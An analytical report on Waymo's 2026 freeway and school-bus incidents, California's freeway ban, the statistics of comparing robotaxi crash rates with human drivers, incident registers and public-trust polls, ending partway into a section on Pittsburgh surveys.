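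By then Waymo had sent its fix to every car and believed that the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. It also had a letter listing five violations since its reassurance of 5 November. A limit on operating hours would have worked whatever the cause turned out to be, and it didn't have to cover the whole city. The district knows when and where its buses stop, so Waymo could have kept its cars off only those streets at those times and lost far fewer trips. A temporary limit like this seems reasonable for the period when Waymo was still finding out whether the fix had worked.

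### What harmless incidents can locate

In every closed-lane incident that led to the November recall, the car left the lane without hitting anything. Suppose one incursion in 200 injures somebody. A company that waited for an injury before acting would, on average, let its cars enter 200 closed lanes. Waymo knew after six incidents that its cars missed ramp-closure signs, and after 13 that they also drove between cones. At the assumed injury rate, the chance that 13 incidents would injure nobody is about 94%.

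AutoSpies reports Waymo's statement that none of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury. By the same arithmetic, 11 incursions without a collision rule out only a collision chance above 24% per incursion. The true chance may well be far lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid obstacles inside a closed lane, but 11 incidents are too few to show that.

Incidents in a fleet also come in clusters, because the cars all run much the same software. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area incidents also happened on one day. If each group of cars met the same closure, the 13 incidents amount to about three independent encounters. A cluster helps investigators find the cause, since seven cars are unlikely to have had the same faulty camera. But counting all 13 incidents separately when estimating how often cars fail at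 closures would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

How soon a company learns of a harmless incident depends on who is watching for it. Waymo's monitoring found the first school-bus event. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded most of the later ones, which is one reason Austin has the longest list of incidents. Atlanta's schools knew of six. A city without cameras on its buses would have a shorter list even if the cars behaved the same way.

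Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo robotaxi from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when it sped through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit, then left the highway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Slade could describe warning signs and lights that the car had driven past. A monitoring program that relied on the car's own labels might have missed the event, because a car that doesn't recognize a construction zone will not record that it entered one.

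When two groups record incidents on the same streets, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose Waymo's monitoring finds 40 cases of cars passing school buses in a city, the bus cameras find 20, and 16 are on both lists. Monitoring found 16 of the cameras' 20 cases, or 80%, so its 40 cases are probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 50. The two lists together contain 44 different cases, so about six are on neither list.

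This method assumes that a case one group misses is no harder than average for the other group to see. Bus cameras and car sensors fail in different ways, which helps, but both might miss a case in heavy fog. The estimated total would then be too low.

### How a limit reaches the car

Waymo can enforce a limit through its maps. If its staff mark a road as closed, the software won't plan a route over it, so the car doesn't have to recognize the hazard itself. This suits scheduled construction and roads that are known to flood, but it doesn't help with cones that a crew set out ten minutes ago.

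Weather controls restrict the cars when conditions make a problem likely. A low trigger takes cars off the road on many harmless days, while a high one leaves them out in some floods. Weather data also describe a whole area, so they can miss water collecting under a particular bridge, and they can't predict a burst water main flooding a road on a dry day.

For everything else, the car has to detect the limit itself and respond correctly. In the San Antonio flood, the car noticed the water and drove on. Freeways make this harder because cars need more room to stop. By the braking formula given earlier, a car on a dry road needs about 62 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 23 from 40 mph. Stopping whenever something looks odd is also dangerous, because a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. Software that weighs the danger of stopping against the danger of driving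 on will sometimes choose wrongly, as Waymo's did in May.

Waymo's June remedy included more remote assistance for cars that have already entered a freeway construction zone. Remote staff can interpret scenes that confuse the software, but they also make mistakes, as the school-bus case in January shows. There can also be too few of them, as seems to have happened during the San Francisco power cut.

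Local officials and police in California now have some means of enforcing limits on driverless cars. Rules that the state's DMV adopted in April 2026 let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that the cars may not enter. Once notified, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave the zone. They must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Police can send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

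These rules suit a car blocking a fire engine better than a car moving at high speed. At 65 mph, a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds and more than two miles in two minutes. According to Freedom Bunker, the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo during the Interstate 280 incident, and several officers used their cruisers to block the car until it stayed back with the rest of the traffic.

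### California's freeway ban

The DMV's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, but the public learned of it only on the 17th. It covers driverless testing and paid rides, and has no end date. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, attributed the ban to two events, and news reports disagree about when they happened. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Groveman says three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November and the traffic break on Interstate 280 happened on the 6th. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives the same dates.

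The Route 101 event probably happened on 5 November, which would place it among the first eight incidents in Waymo's recall. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), published on 17 November, places both this event and the traffic break "last week", which would mean the week of the 9th. That would fit the three incidents that Waymo dates to 9 November, and the number of cars also matches. But Groveman gives exact dates, and KQED's phrase would move the traffic break to a later week as well. If the 5 November date is right, cars entered closed lanes three more times four days after Burlingame and two days before the order.

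Waymo responded by also stopping freeway driving in its other cities, which California had no power to require. It then filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo says that nobody was hurt, that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents", and that the recalls are "standard steps" in validating its technology as it moves to more complex driving. The phrase "standard steps" appears in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo's account has some merit. The company found several of these faults itself, usually acted within days, and published filings that describe its mistakes in some detail. By its own figures, its cars also have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A company that expands its operating boundary will meet new conditions, and learning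 about them from incidents without injuries is better than the alternatives.

The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because of "recurring incursions" into zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Groveman stressed that the latest incidents happened after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

Whether the incidents were isolated depends on how many closures the cars met. If they failed at 11 of 10,000 closures in October and early November, the failure rate was about one in 900. If they failed at 11 of 200, it was more than one in 20. The fleet's total trips and overall crash rate don't give the number of closures, which only Waymo could readily count.

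The recurrence is also evidence about the company's judgment. In June Waymo decided its fix was good enough to return its cars to freeways, but by November they were entering closed lanes again. A regulator can't inspect every line of the software, so it has to rely on the company to judge whether a repair has worked. Eleven harmless incidents after a repair can therefore justify a stronger response than the 13 before it. The DMV has the stronger argument about freeways, even if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall.

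The ban still covers every freeway mile in California, although few of them contain a construction zone at any given moment. It could also change the length and cost of many trips, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Some riders will presumably take human-driven cars instead, with whatever risk that brings. A narrower rule might have kept the cars off only those freeways with scheduled roadworks.

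Waymo had already added measures against planned closures, but its cars still entered closed lanes. The traffic break on Interstate 280 could have happened on any freeway at any hour. A limit that kept the cars away from construction zones and police operations would have relied on the cars to recognize both, and their ability to do so was in doubt.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV has not published a numerical standard for this. By the rule of three, showing that the cars fail at fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without a failure. Waymo can collect some of these by driving past real roadworks, and stage or simulate others. If it changes the software again along the way, it will have to argue that the earlier closures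 still count.

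## Crash rates and incident registers across whole fleets

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, yet the company reports that they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Its comparison uses the number of crashes and miles driven for its fleet and for human drivers. Most of the work goes into making sure that both sets of figures cover similar driving and the same kinds of crashes.

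### Matching a fleet with human drivers

Human crash rates vary widely by place. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). A fleet in Boston could therefore have a lower crash rate than the national average for human drivers but a higher one than local drivers. To make the comparison fairer, analysts count only human crashes and miles from the areas where the fleet operates and the types of road it uses. Waymo also excludes human-driven vehicles other than passenger vehicles.

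A fleet's crash rate and the human rate it is compared with must also count the same thing. Police record a collision between two human drivers as one crash, though it involves two crashed vehicles. A collision between a robotaxi and a human driver adds one to the fleet's count. Analysts therefore count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Waymo estimates that for every million miles driven by humans in the US in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make a fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers look almost 1.8 times as high as it is.

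Human drivers often don't report their crashes to the police, while companies running autonomous vehicles have to report even minor ones to NHTSA. By NHTSA's estimate, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 100 reported crashes correspond to about 147 actual ones. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate in its comparisons to correct for this. Without the correction, its latest figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be about 74%.

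The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, instead removed minor events from the fleet data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the 736.

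The researchers' judgment of which crashes were reportable is subjective, but police involvement is a rough check on it. Police involvement appears in the filings for 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers counted the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo's mileage figures.

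The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 64 crashes, since the human side has about 900,000. If R is the ratio of the two rates and n is the fleet's number of crashes, the 95% interval is roughly

R × e^(±1.96/√n)

With R at 0.315 and n at 64, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's rate was probably 60% to 75% lower than that of human drivers. For crashes with cyclists the ratio was 1.19, but Waymo's cars had only three reportable ones, so the same formula gives a much wider interval, from 0.38 to 3.69. On that evidence, their rate of such crashes could have been anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times it.

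### Results by type of crash

Waymo's own researchers published much more detailed results in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which sorted crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the injury crash rate was 96% lower than for human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Injury crash rates were also significantly lower for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and for single-vehicle crashes. No type was significantly worse, although the mileage could easily be too low to detect a real difference in rare types.

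Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The table shows injury crashes for seven of the types. The human figures are how many average drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
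| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The intersection figure is still 96% at nearly five times the mileage. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because other drivers run into its cars. In the IIHS data, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, and the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead in two.

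Waymo had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. Because there were so few crashes, the interval for that reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash in this category only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity, so one or two missing reports could noticeably change the figure.

Some of the reduction in injuries also comes from empty cars instead of better driving, because an empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty, and most of those crashes caused only property damage. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an inflated airbag were also 82% lower. This is a good argument that empty cars explain only a small part of the result.

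These categories describe the type of collision but not the conditions in which it happened. Analysts can rarely account for those conditions, because they don't know how many miles people drive in rain or at night on particular streets. Two of the 64 IIHS crashes happened on wet roads and 26 in the dark, but without the mileage for those conditions, the counts can't show whether Waymo's cars cope worse with rain or darkness.

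### How much the choice of human benchmark matters

The two sets of results differ for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its largest reduction in any city, while IIHS found a rate of reportable crashes only 35% lower. This is partly because IIHS included crashes without injuries, but the human injury rates also differ, as the table shows in crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's rate | Human rate used by Waymo | Human rate found by IIHS | IIHS rate, adjusted for unreported crashes |
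| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

The last column applies Waymo's 32% correction to the IIHS figures. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains almost all of the gap between the two human rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is still 3.6 times the adjusted IIHS rate, probably because Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. With the adjusted IIHS rate, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%.

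Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle, because a car that drives mostly downtown should be compared with human drivers there. But it depends on estimates of how far people drive in each small area, which are harder to check than a citywide total. Under either method, Waymo's cars had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers.

Waymo's human benchmark still covers only surface streets, because the company considers its freeway mileage too small for a separate comparison. Waymo doesn't say clearly whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. If a tenth were freeway miles and every injury crash happened on a street, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 80%. But the comparison doesn't measure how safely the cars drive on freeways, where California's DMV has banned them.

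### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most companies don't publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines how likely each type of crash is once a crash has happened, which doesn't require mileage. Jang used a language model to sort companies' descriptions of their crashes into the types used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covered 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, and the main results used the 576 with no driver on board.

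Two differences appeared under every definition of a reportable crash. The share of autonomous vehicles' crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The single-vehicle result is firmer. The model tended to put too many crashes in that category, so correcting its errors widens the gap. Jang couldn't check the turning crashes in the same way, because the filings don't record which way the vehicles were heading.

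Both results agree with the large reductions that Kusano and colleagues found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but neither result can show on its own that automated cars crash less. If turning crashes fall from 20 to 5 of every 100 crashes, the fleet may have fewer turning crashes or more crashes of other types.

For rear-end crashes, Jang used the number of cars struck from behind as a substitute for mileage. Every rear-end crash has a striking car and a struck one, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1 among human drivers. For automated cars it was 0.12, or about one striking car for every eight struck. This method assumes that other drivers hit automated cars only in proportion to how much those cars drive. If sudden braking makes automated cars easier to hit, the ratio understates how often they hit other cars for the distance they drive.

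Jang also found that towing can be a misleading sign of a serious crash. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Companies tow an automated car that can't keep driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash made serious reversing crashes look ten times as common as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

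### Carrying a record from one domain to another

A company that opens in a new city wants to rely on its record elsewhere. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, approached this as an insurer would. An insurer who has to set a price for a city combines that city's own crash rate with the average over all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

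The weight Z is w/(w + K), where w is the miles driven in the city. K is larger when rates within a city fluctuate a lot and smaller when cities truly differ. Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, between June 2025 and April 2026, and estimated the mileage from the company's published totals. The average was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Weight Z | Estimate |
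| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record would count for half of the estimate only after 56 million miles of driving there, and for 90% after about 500 million. Even in Phoenix, the largest market, more than half of the estimate comes from the average.

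The average is a poor guide to a new city, however. When Jang predicted each city from the other three, a model with one shared rate did far worse than models that let cities differ. Giving more weight to cities with similar roads, population and human crash records did no better than treating all the cities alike, and simulations suggested that detecting an advantage reliably would take about 12 cities.

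For cities where Waymo had no record in the data, the top of the 95% range was 19 times the bottom for Denver, 58 times for Boston and about 250 times for Miami. The central estimates, between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, are implausibly low compared with the table above. The published formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, which would multiply the estimates by about six for the main version. Waymo now carries riders in Denver, so its record there could be used to test the forecast.

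Jang acknowledges that the measure of similarity may miss risks specific to automated cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Two cities can have similar human crash statistics but differ in how often crews close lanes. The same problem arises within a city when a fleet moves from streets to freeways, or when its software changes. Waymo combines all its software versions in its safety figures because each version alone would have too few miles, so a fault introduced by one release, as the school-bus fault was, could go unnoticed in the total.

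### A safe average with a dangerous exception

A hypothetical fleet shows how a company's average and a regulator's ban can both be right. The fleet drives 98 million miles on streets and 2 million on freeways. Human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on streets and one per million on freeways. The fleet has 0.7 per million on streets and 0.2 per million in ordinary freeway driving. It also encounters 400 closed freeway lanes and enters 20 of them, and one in five of those entries injures somebody.

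| | Fleet's injury crashes | Human drivers' injury crashes over the same miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Streets | 68.6 | 392 |
| Freeways, ordinary driving | 0.4 | 2 (closed lanes included) |
| Freeways, closed lanes | 4 | Counted above |
| Total | 73 | 394 |

The fleet has 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but more than twice as many on freeways. A freeway ban would make the roads safer, even if human drivers took over all its freeway trips. It would also leave the fleet's average almost unchanged.

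The result depends on how often an entry injures somebody. If one entry in 100 did so, instead of one in five, the fleet would have 0.6 injury crashes on freeways, compared with 2 for human drivers, and the ban would do harm. At 8%, the two numbers would be equal. Waymo's 11 harmless entries in October and November 2026 rule out only rates above 24%, so they don't show whether the rate for its cars is above or below 8%.

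A regulator who must decide before anyone knows the figure can reasonably keep the cars off freeways for a while. The people in the closed lanes are construction workers, who bear the risk without being passengers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues that these cars should be judged by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" instead of a single viral video, according to a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive. That is good advice for judging whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers in general, but it works badly for a condition that makes up a tiny share of those miles.

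### What companies must report to NHTSA

The crash data in all these studies come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA set it up mainly to find defects, so the reports are hard to use for calculating crash rates. Companies don't have to report their miles, and until 2025 they had to report contacts as slight as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

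Under new thresholds that took effect in June 2025, companies must report any crash with more than $1,000 in property damage (Waymo, 2025). Below that, they report only crashes that involve a single vehicle or in which the automated car struck something. For example, a company doesn't have to report a crash in which a human driver does $500 of damage to its waiting robotaxi. This rule suits a regulator looking for faults in the robotaxi, but no data on human drivers follow it, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with a human one. Injury and airbag crashes are still comparable because companies must report all of them.

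Companies write the crash descriptions, which can affect what readers learn. In Jang's data, separate fields on the point of contact identified 26 crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle. The language model, which read only the descriptions, classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of these. Of the 512 filings that named a police agency elsewhere on the form, at least 237 didn't mention the police in the description.

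Events without a crash generally don't enter these data. Waymo's cars hit nobody when they entered closed lanes on Route 101, according to the company's statement in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), so the incidents that led to California's ban would not appear in a register of crashes. Most of the 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's power cut would also be missing. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) reports that robotaxis in the city had also repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles. Someone may die because a robotaxi delayed a fire engine, even if there was no collision.

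Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its miles by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. Analysts could then calculate crash rates for each company and city without spending months cleaning the data. They still couldn't calculate how often cars fail at closed lanes, because that would require a count of the closed lanes the cars encountered.

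### Registers built from news reports

Outside road traffic, few rules require companies to report incidents with AI systems, so researchers often rely on the press. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Suppose press reports about a delivery robot rise from 20 to 60 in a year while its mileage grows from 10 million to 50 million. If journalists cover the same share of incidents in both years, incidents per mile have fallen by 40%. If journalists have lost interest and cover half the share they used to, incidents per mile have risen by 20%. The report counts alone cannot distinguish between these cases. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute levels because a constant bias cancels out when one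 year's figure is divided by another's. Where the evidence is too thin to establish a trend, they recommend leaving it unclassified.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to account for miles driven when analysing the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports. They compared its 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 with the automated miles that companies reported to California's DMV. They also corrected for delays, since an incident took 170 days on average to be recorded. A statistical model then assigned each month to one of six risk levels.

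They chose driverless cars because they could check the result against California's mandatory collision reports. They concluded that a model working from press reports was not enough by itself, and that experts should use its output alongside other evidence to judge whether a harm is rare, spreading or under control. The small numbers help explain why. More than half of the 128 months had no incidents, and the database recorded only 75 in over ten years, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 977 in three and a half years of federal filings.

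Crash rates based on California's test mileage can also mislead, because that mileage excludes commercial service. As a company moves its cars from testing to paid rides, incidents continue but the recorded miles no longer grow with them, so the calculated rate rises even if the cars drive no worse.

A register without exposure data is still useful for finding kinds of failure. One report of a robotaxi driving into a flood is enough to put floods on a developer's list, and the Good-Turing method estimates from the counts alone how often new kinds will turn up. But a failure that journalists find dull may happen every day without entering the register.

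### Reports on surgical robots

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a register for medical devices. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their products. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients can add reports of their own.

The reports on surgical robots contain less evidence about autonomy than their number suggests, because a surgeon operates most of these machines with hand controls. If a patient is burned, the cause may be worn insulation on an instrument, the surgeon's movement or a complication that could have happened with ordinary tools. Anyone studying the limits of autonomous surgery would first have to pick out the few reports about tasks a robot carries out by itself, such as cutting bone along a planned path.

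The register also doesn't include the number of operations surgeons performed with each robot. Suppose it holds 200 reports of broken instrument tips for one robot and 50 for another. If surgeons used the first in a million operations and the second in 100,000, the tips broke in 2 of every 10,000 operations with the first and 5 with the second. A hospital that chose by the number of reports would buy the less reliable robot. An engineer at either company could still learn from the reports that the tips break, and start looking for the cause.

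## How accidents and the learning process affect public trust

Most people never see crash rates or incident registers. They judge autonomous machines by news reports, the cars they encounter on the street and sometimes a ride. Their *trust* in a machine is what they believe about it and what they are willing to do because of that belief, such as riding in a robotaxi or supporting a service in their town. The machine is *trustworthy* to the extent that its performance justifies the belief.

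People can trust a machine too little. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 citizens, found that in May 2026, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. Going by the crash rates that Waymo and the IIHS calculated, Waymo's driverless cars are safer than cars driven by an average person. But the question didn't name a company, so some people may have had less proven cars in mind. People can also trust a machine too much, as Uber's inattentive safety operator did in Tempe.

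An autonomous car's failure rate depends on the conditions, so well-founded trust should too, and for some people it does. YouGov (2025) polled 1,002 adults in August 2025. Of these, 29% said they would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, 11% said they would be comfortable in any conditions, and more than half said they would not be comfortable in any circumstances.

### Fear of driverless cars since 2017

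AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The table shows the results alongside accidents in the news.

| Poll | Afraid | What had happened since the previous poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Deaths in Uber and Tesla crashes, March 2018 |
| 2019 | 71% | |
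| 2021 | 54% | AAA changed its method in 2020 |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | Crashes blamed on over-reliance on driver assistance |
| 2024 | 66% | A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

Public fear of self-driving vehicles was falling before the Tempe death, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reported a ten-point rise afterwards, and its *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) found little change a year later. But Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) names two fatal crashes in March 2018. The second involved a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that still needs a driver's attention, and a poll in April can't separate the effects of the two crashes.

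The drop to 54% in 2021, reported by The Georgia Sun (2021), may not reflect a recovery in trust, because AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) states that a change of method makes its results not directly comparable with those from earlier years.

The largest rise in fear of self-driving cars came in early 2023, months before the accident involving a driverless Cruise car. In WTOP's *AAA* (2023), AAA's director of automotive research connected the rise with high-profile crashes caused by over-reliance on the technology already in people's cars, which still need a driver. In the first poll after the Cruise accident, fear was slightly lower, at 66%, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). People may put every car that steers itself into one category, in which case Waymo's reputation depends partly on how Tesla's customers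 behave. Or the Cruise accident may have caused alarm that faded before AAA's poll.

Small changes between AAA's polls are weak evidence that drivers' opinions have changed. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that the January 2025 poll covered 888 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.4 points. The difference between two polls of that size has a margin of error of about 6.2 points, so the fall from 66% to the 61% given by InsideEVs could be due to chance. The 13-point rise in 2023 was almost certainly too large to be due to chance.

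The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports on a separate survey that put the same questions to about 2,000 people each year. Trust in cars that drive themselves without supervision declined over the period, as did comfort with robotaxis, while trust in driver assistance rose. The researchers suggest that news of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes contributed to the declines, but they didn't ask people for their reasons.

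The surveys included 316 drivers who took part both near the start and near the end of the period. Of those who had at first preferred one of the two highest levels of automation, 57% later chose a lower one, while nearly half of those who had first preferred no automation moved up. The downward shift may not reflect disillusionment. Someone who starts at the top of a scale can only move down, so people who answered somewhat at random would also drift towards the middle. The yearly samples are therefore better evidence of a decline.

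### A year of recalls

Trust in robotaxis should have fallen over the winter of 2025–26 if publicised mistakes steadily eroded it. YouGov polled 1,164 citizens in September 2025 for *Driverless Cars* (2025) and repeated many of the questions in May 2026.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very or somewhat worried about driverless cars | 75% | 69% |
| Very or somewhat enthusiastic | 25% | 32% |
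| Expect widespread use to increase deaths and injuries | 42% | 34% |
| Support driverless taxis in their own town | 24% | 31% |
| Oppose them there | 58% | 51% |
| Believe that their town already has them | 12% | 19% |

Between the two polls, Waymo recalled its software over how its cars behaved around school buses, its cars blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut, one hit a child in Santa Monica, and another drove into floodwater. Opinion nevertheless improved on every question in the table. Each change is slightly larger than the margin of error for a difference between the polls, which is about 5.4 points. Enthusiasm was 26% in March 2025, when YouGov polled 1,109 citizens, so the improvement seems to have started only after September.

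The incidents may still have done damage, since opinion might have improved more without them. Robotaxis also became more familiar in the meantime, because more people had them in their town. The polls did not yet reflect the worst of the freeway incidents. The construction-zone recall came in July 2026 and California's freeway ban in November.

Gallup found in October 2025 that 13% of Americans regarded driverless vehicles as the safest option, down from 18% in 2018, according to the Miami Herald. People in other countries are wary too. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy, the highest share of the eight.

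### Riders and people who have never ridden

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 40% of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else.

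Pew's survey doesn't show whether a ride changes people's minds, because people who are comfortable with the idea are also more likely to take a ride. Out of every 1,000 adults surveyed, about 50 had ridden, of whom 20 were comfortable, and 930 had not, of whom about 46 were comfortable. So 20 of the 66 comfortable people (30%) had ridden, compared with about 3% of the rest. Even if riding had no effect, the same figures would appear as long as comfortable people were about nine times as likely to try it.

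Selection could account for much of the ninefold difference, because other gaps in who rides are just as wide. In a University of Texas survey of 8,567 people, the TBD National Center found that adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 64.

Cox Automotive, a company that serves car dealers, asked riders whether their view of autonomous vehicles had changed. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% had a better opinion after riding. This is stronger evidence of an effect, but it relies on people remembering what they used to think and covers only those willing to ride. To find out how a ride affects frightened people, researchers would have to offer free rides to a random half of a wary group and question both halves afterwards.

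Surveys differ widely on how many Americans have ridden in a robotaxi. Pew found 5% in February 2026 and YouGov 4% in May, but Cox found 18% in the autumn, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. A rise from 5% to 18% would mean roughly 35 million new riders since February. At the 450,000 trips a week it reported in January, Waymo, the country's largest service, would have provided about 14 million trips in that time, many of them to repeat customers. Growth since January can't plausibly close the gap, so Cox probably surveyed people who ride more, or its respondents understood the question differently.

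Riders also learn little about rare failures from a pleasant trip. Ten trips without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 26% per trip. Riders who conclude that the cars are safer than human drivers are probably right, but their evidence is mostly about comfort and ordinary streets.

### Pittsburgh before and after Tempe

Cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh had been sharing the road with test cars since 2016. BikePGH, a local cycling and walking group, surveyed them in early 2017 and again two years later, after one of Uber's test cars had killed a woman walking a bicycle in Tempe. The first survey had 1,119 responses. The second had 795, according to BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019).

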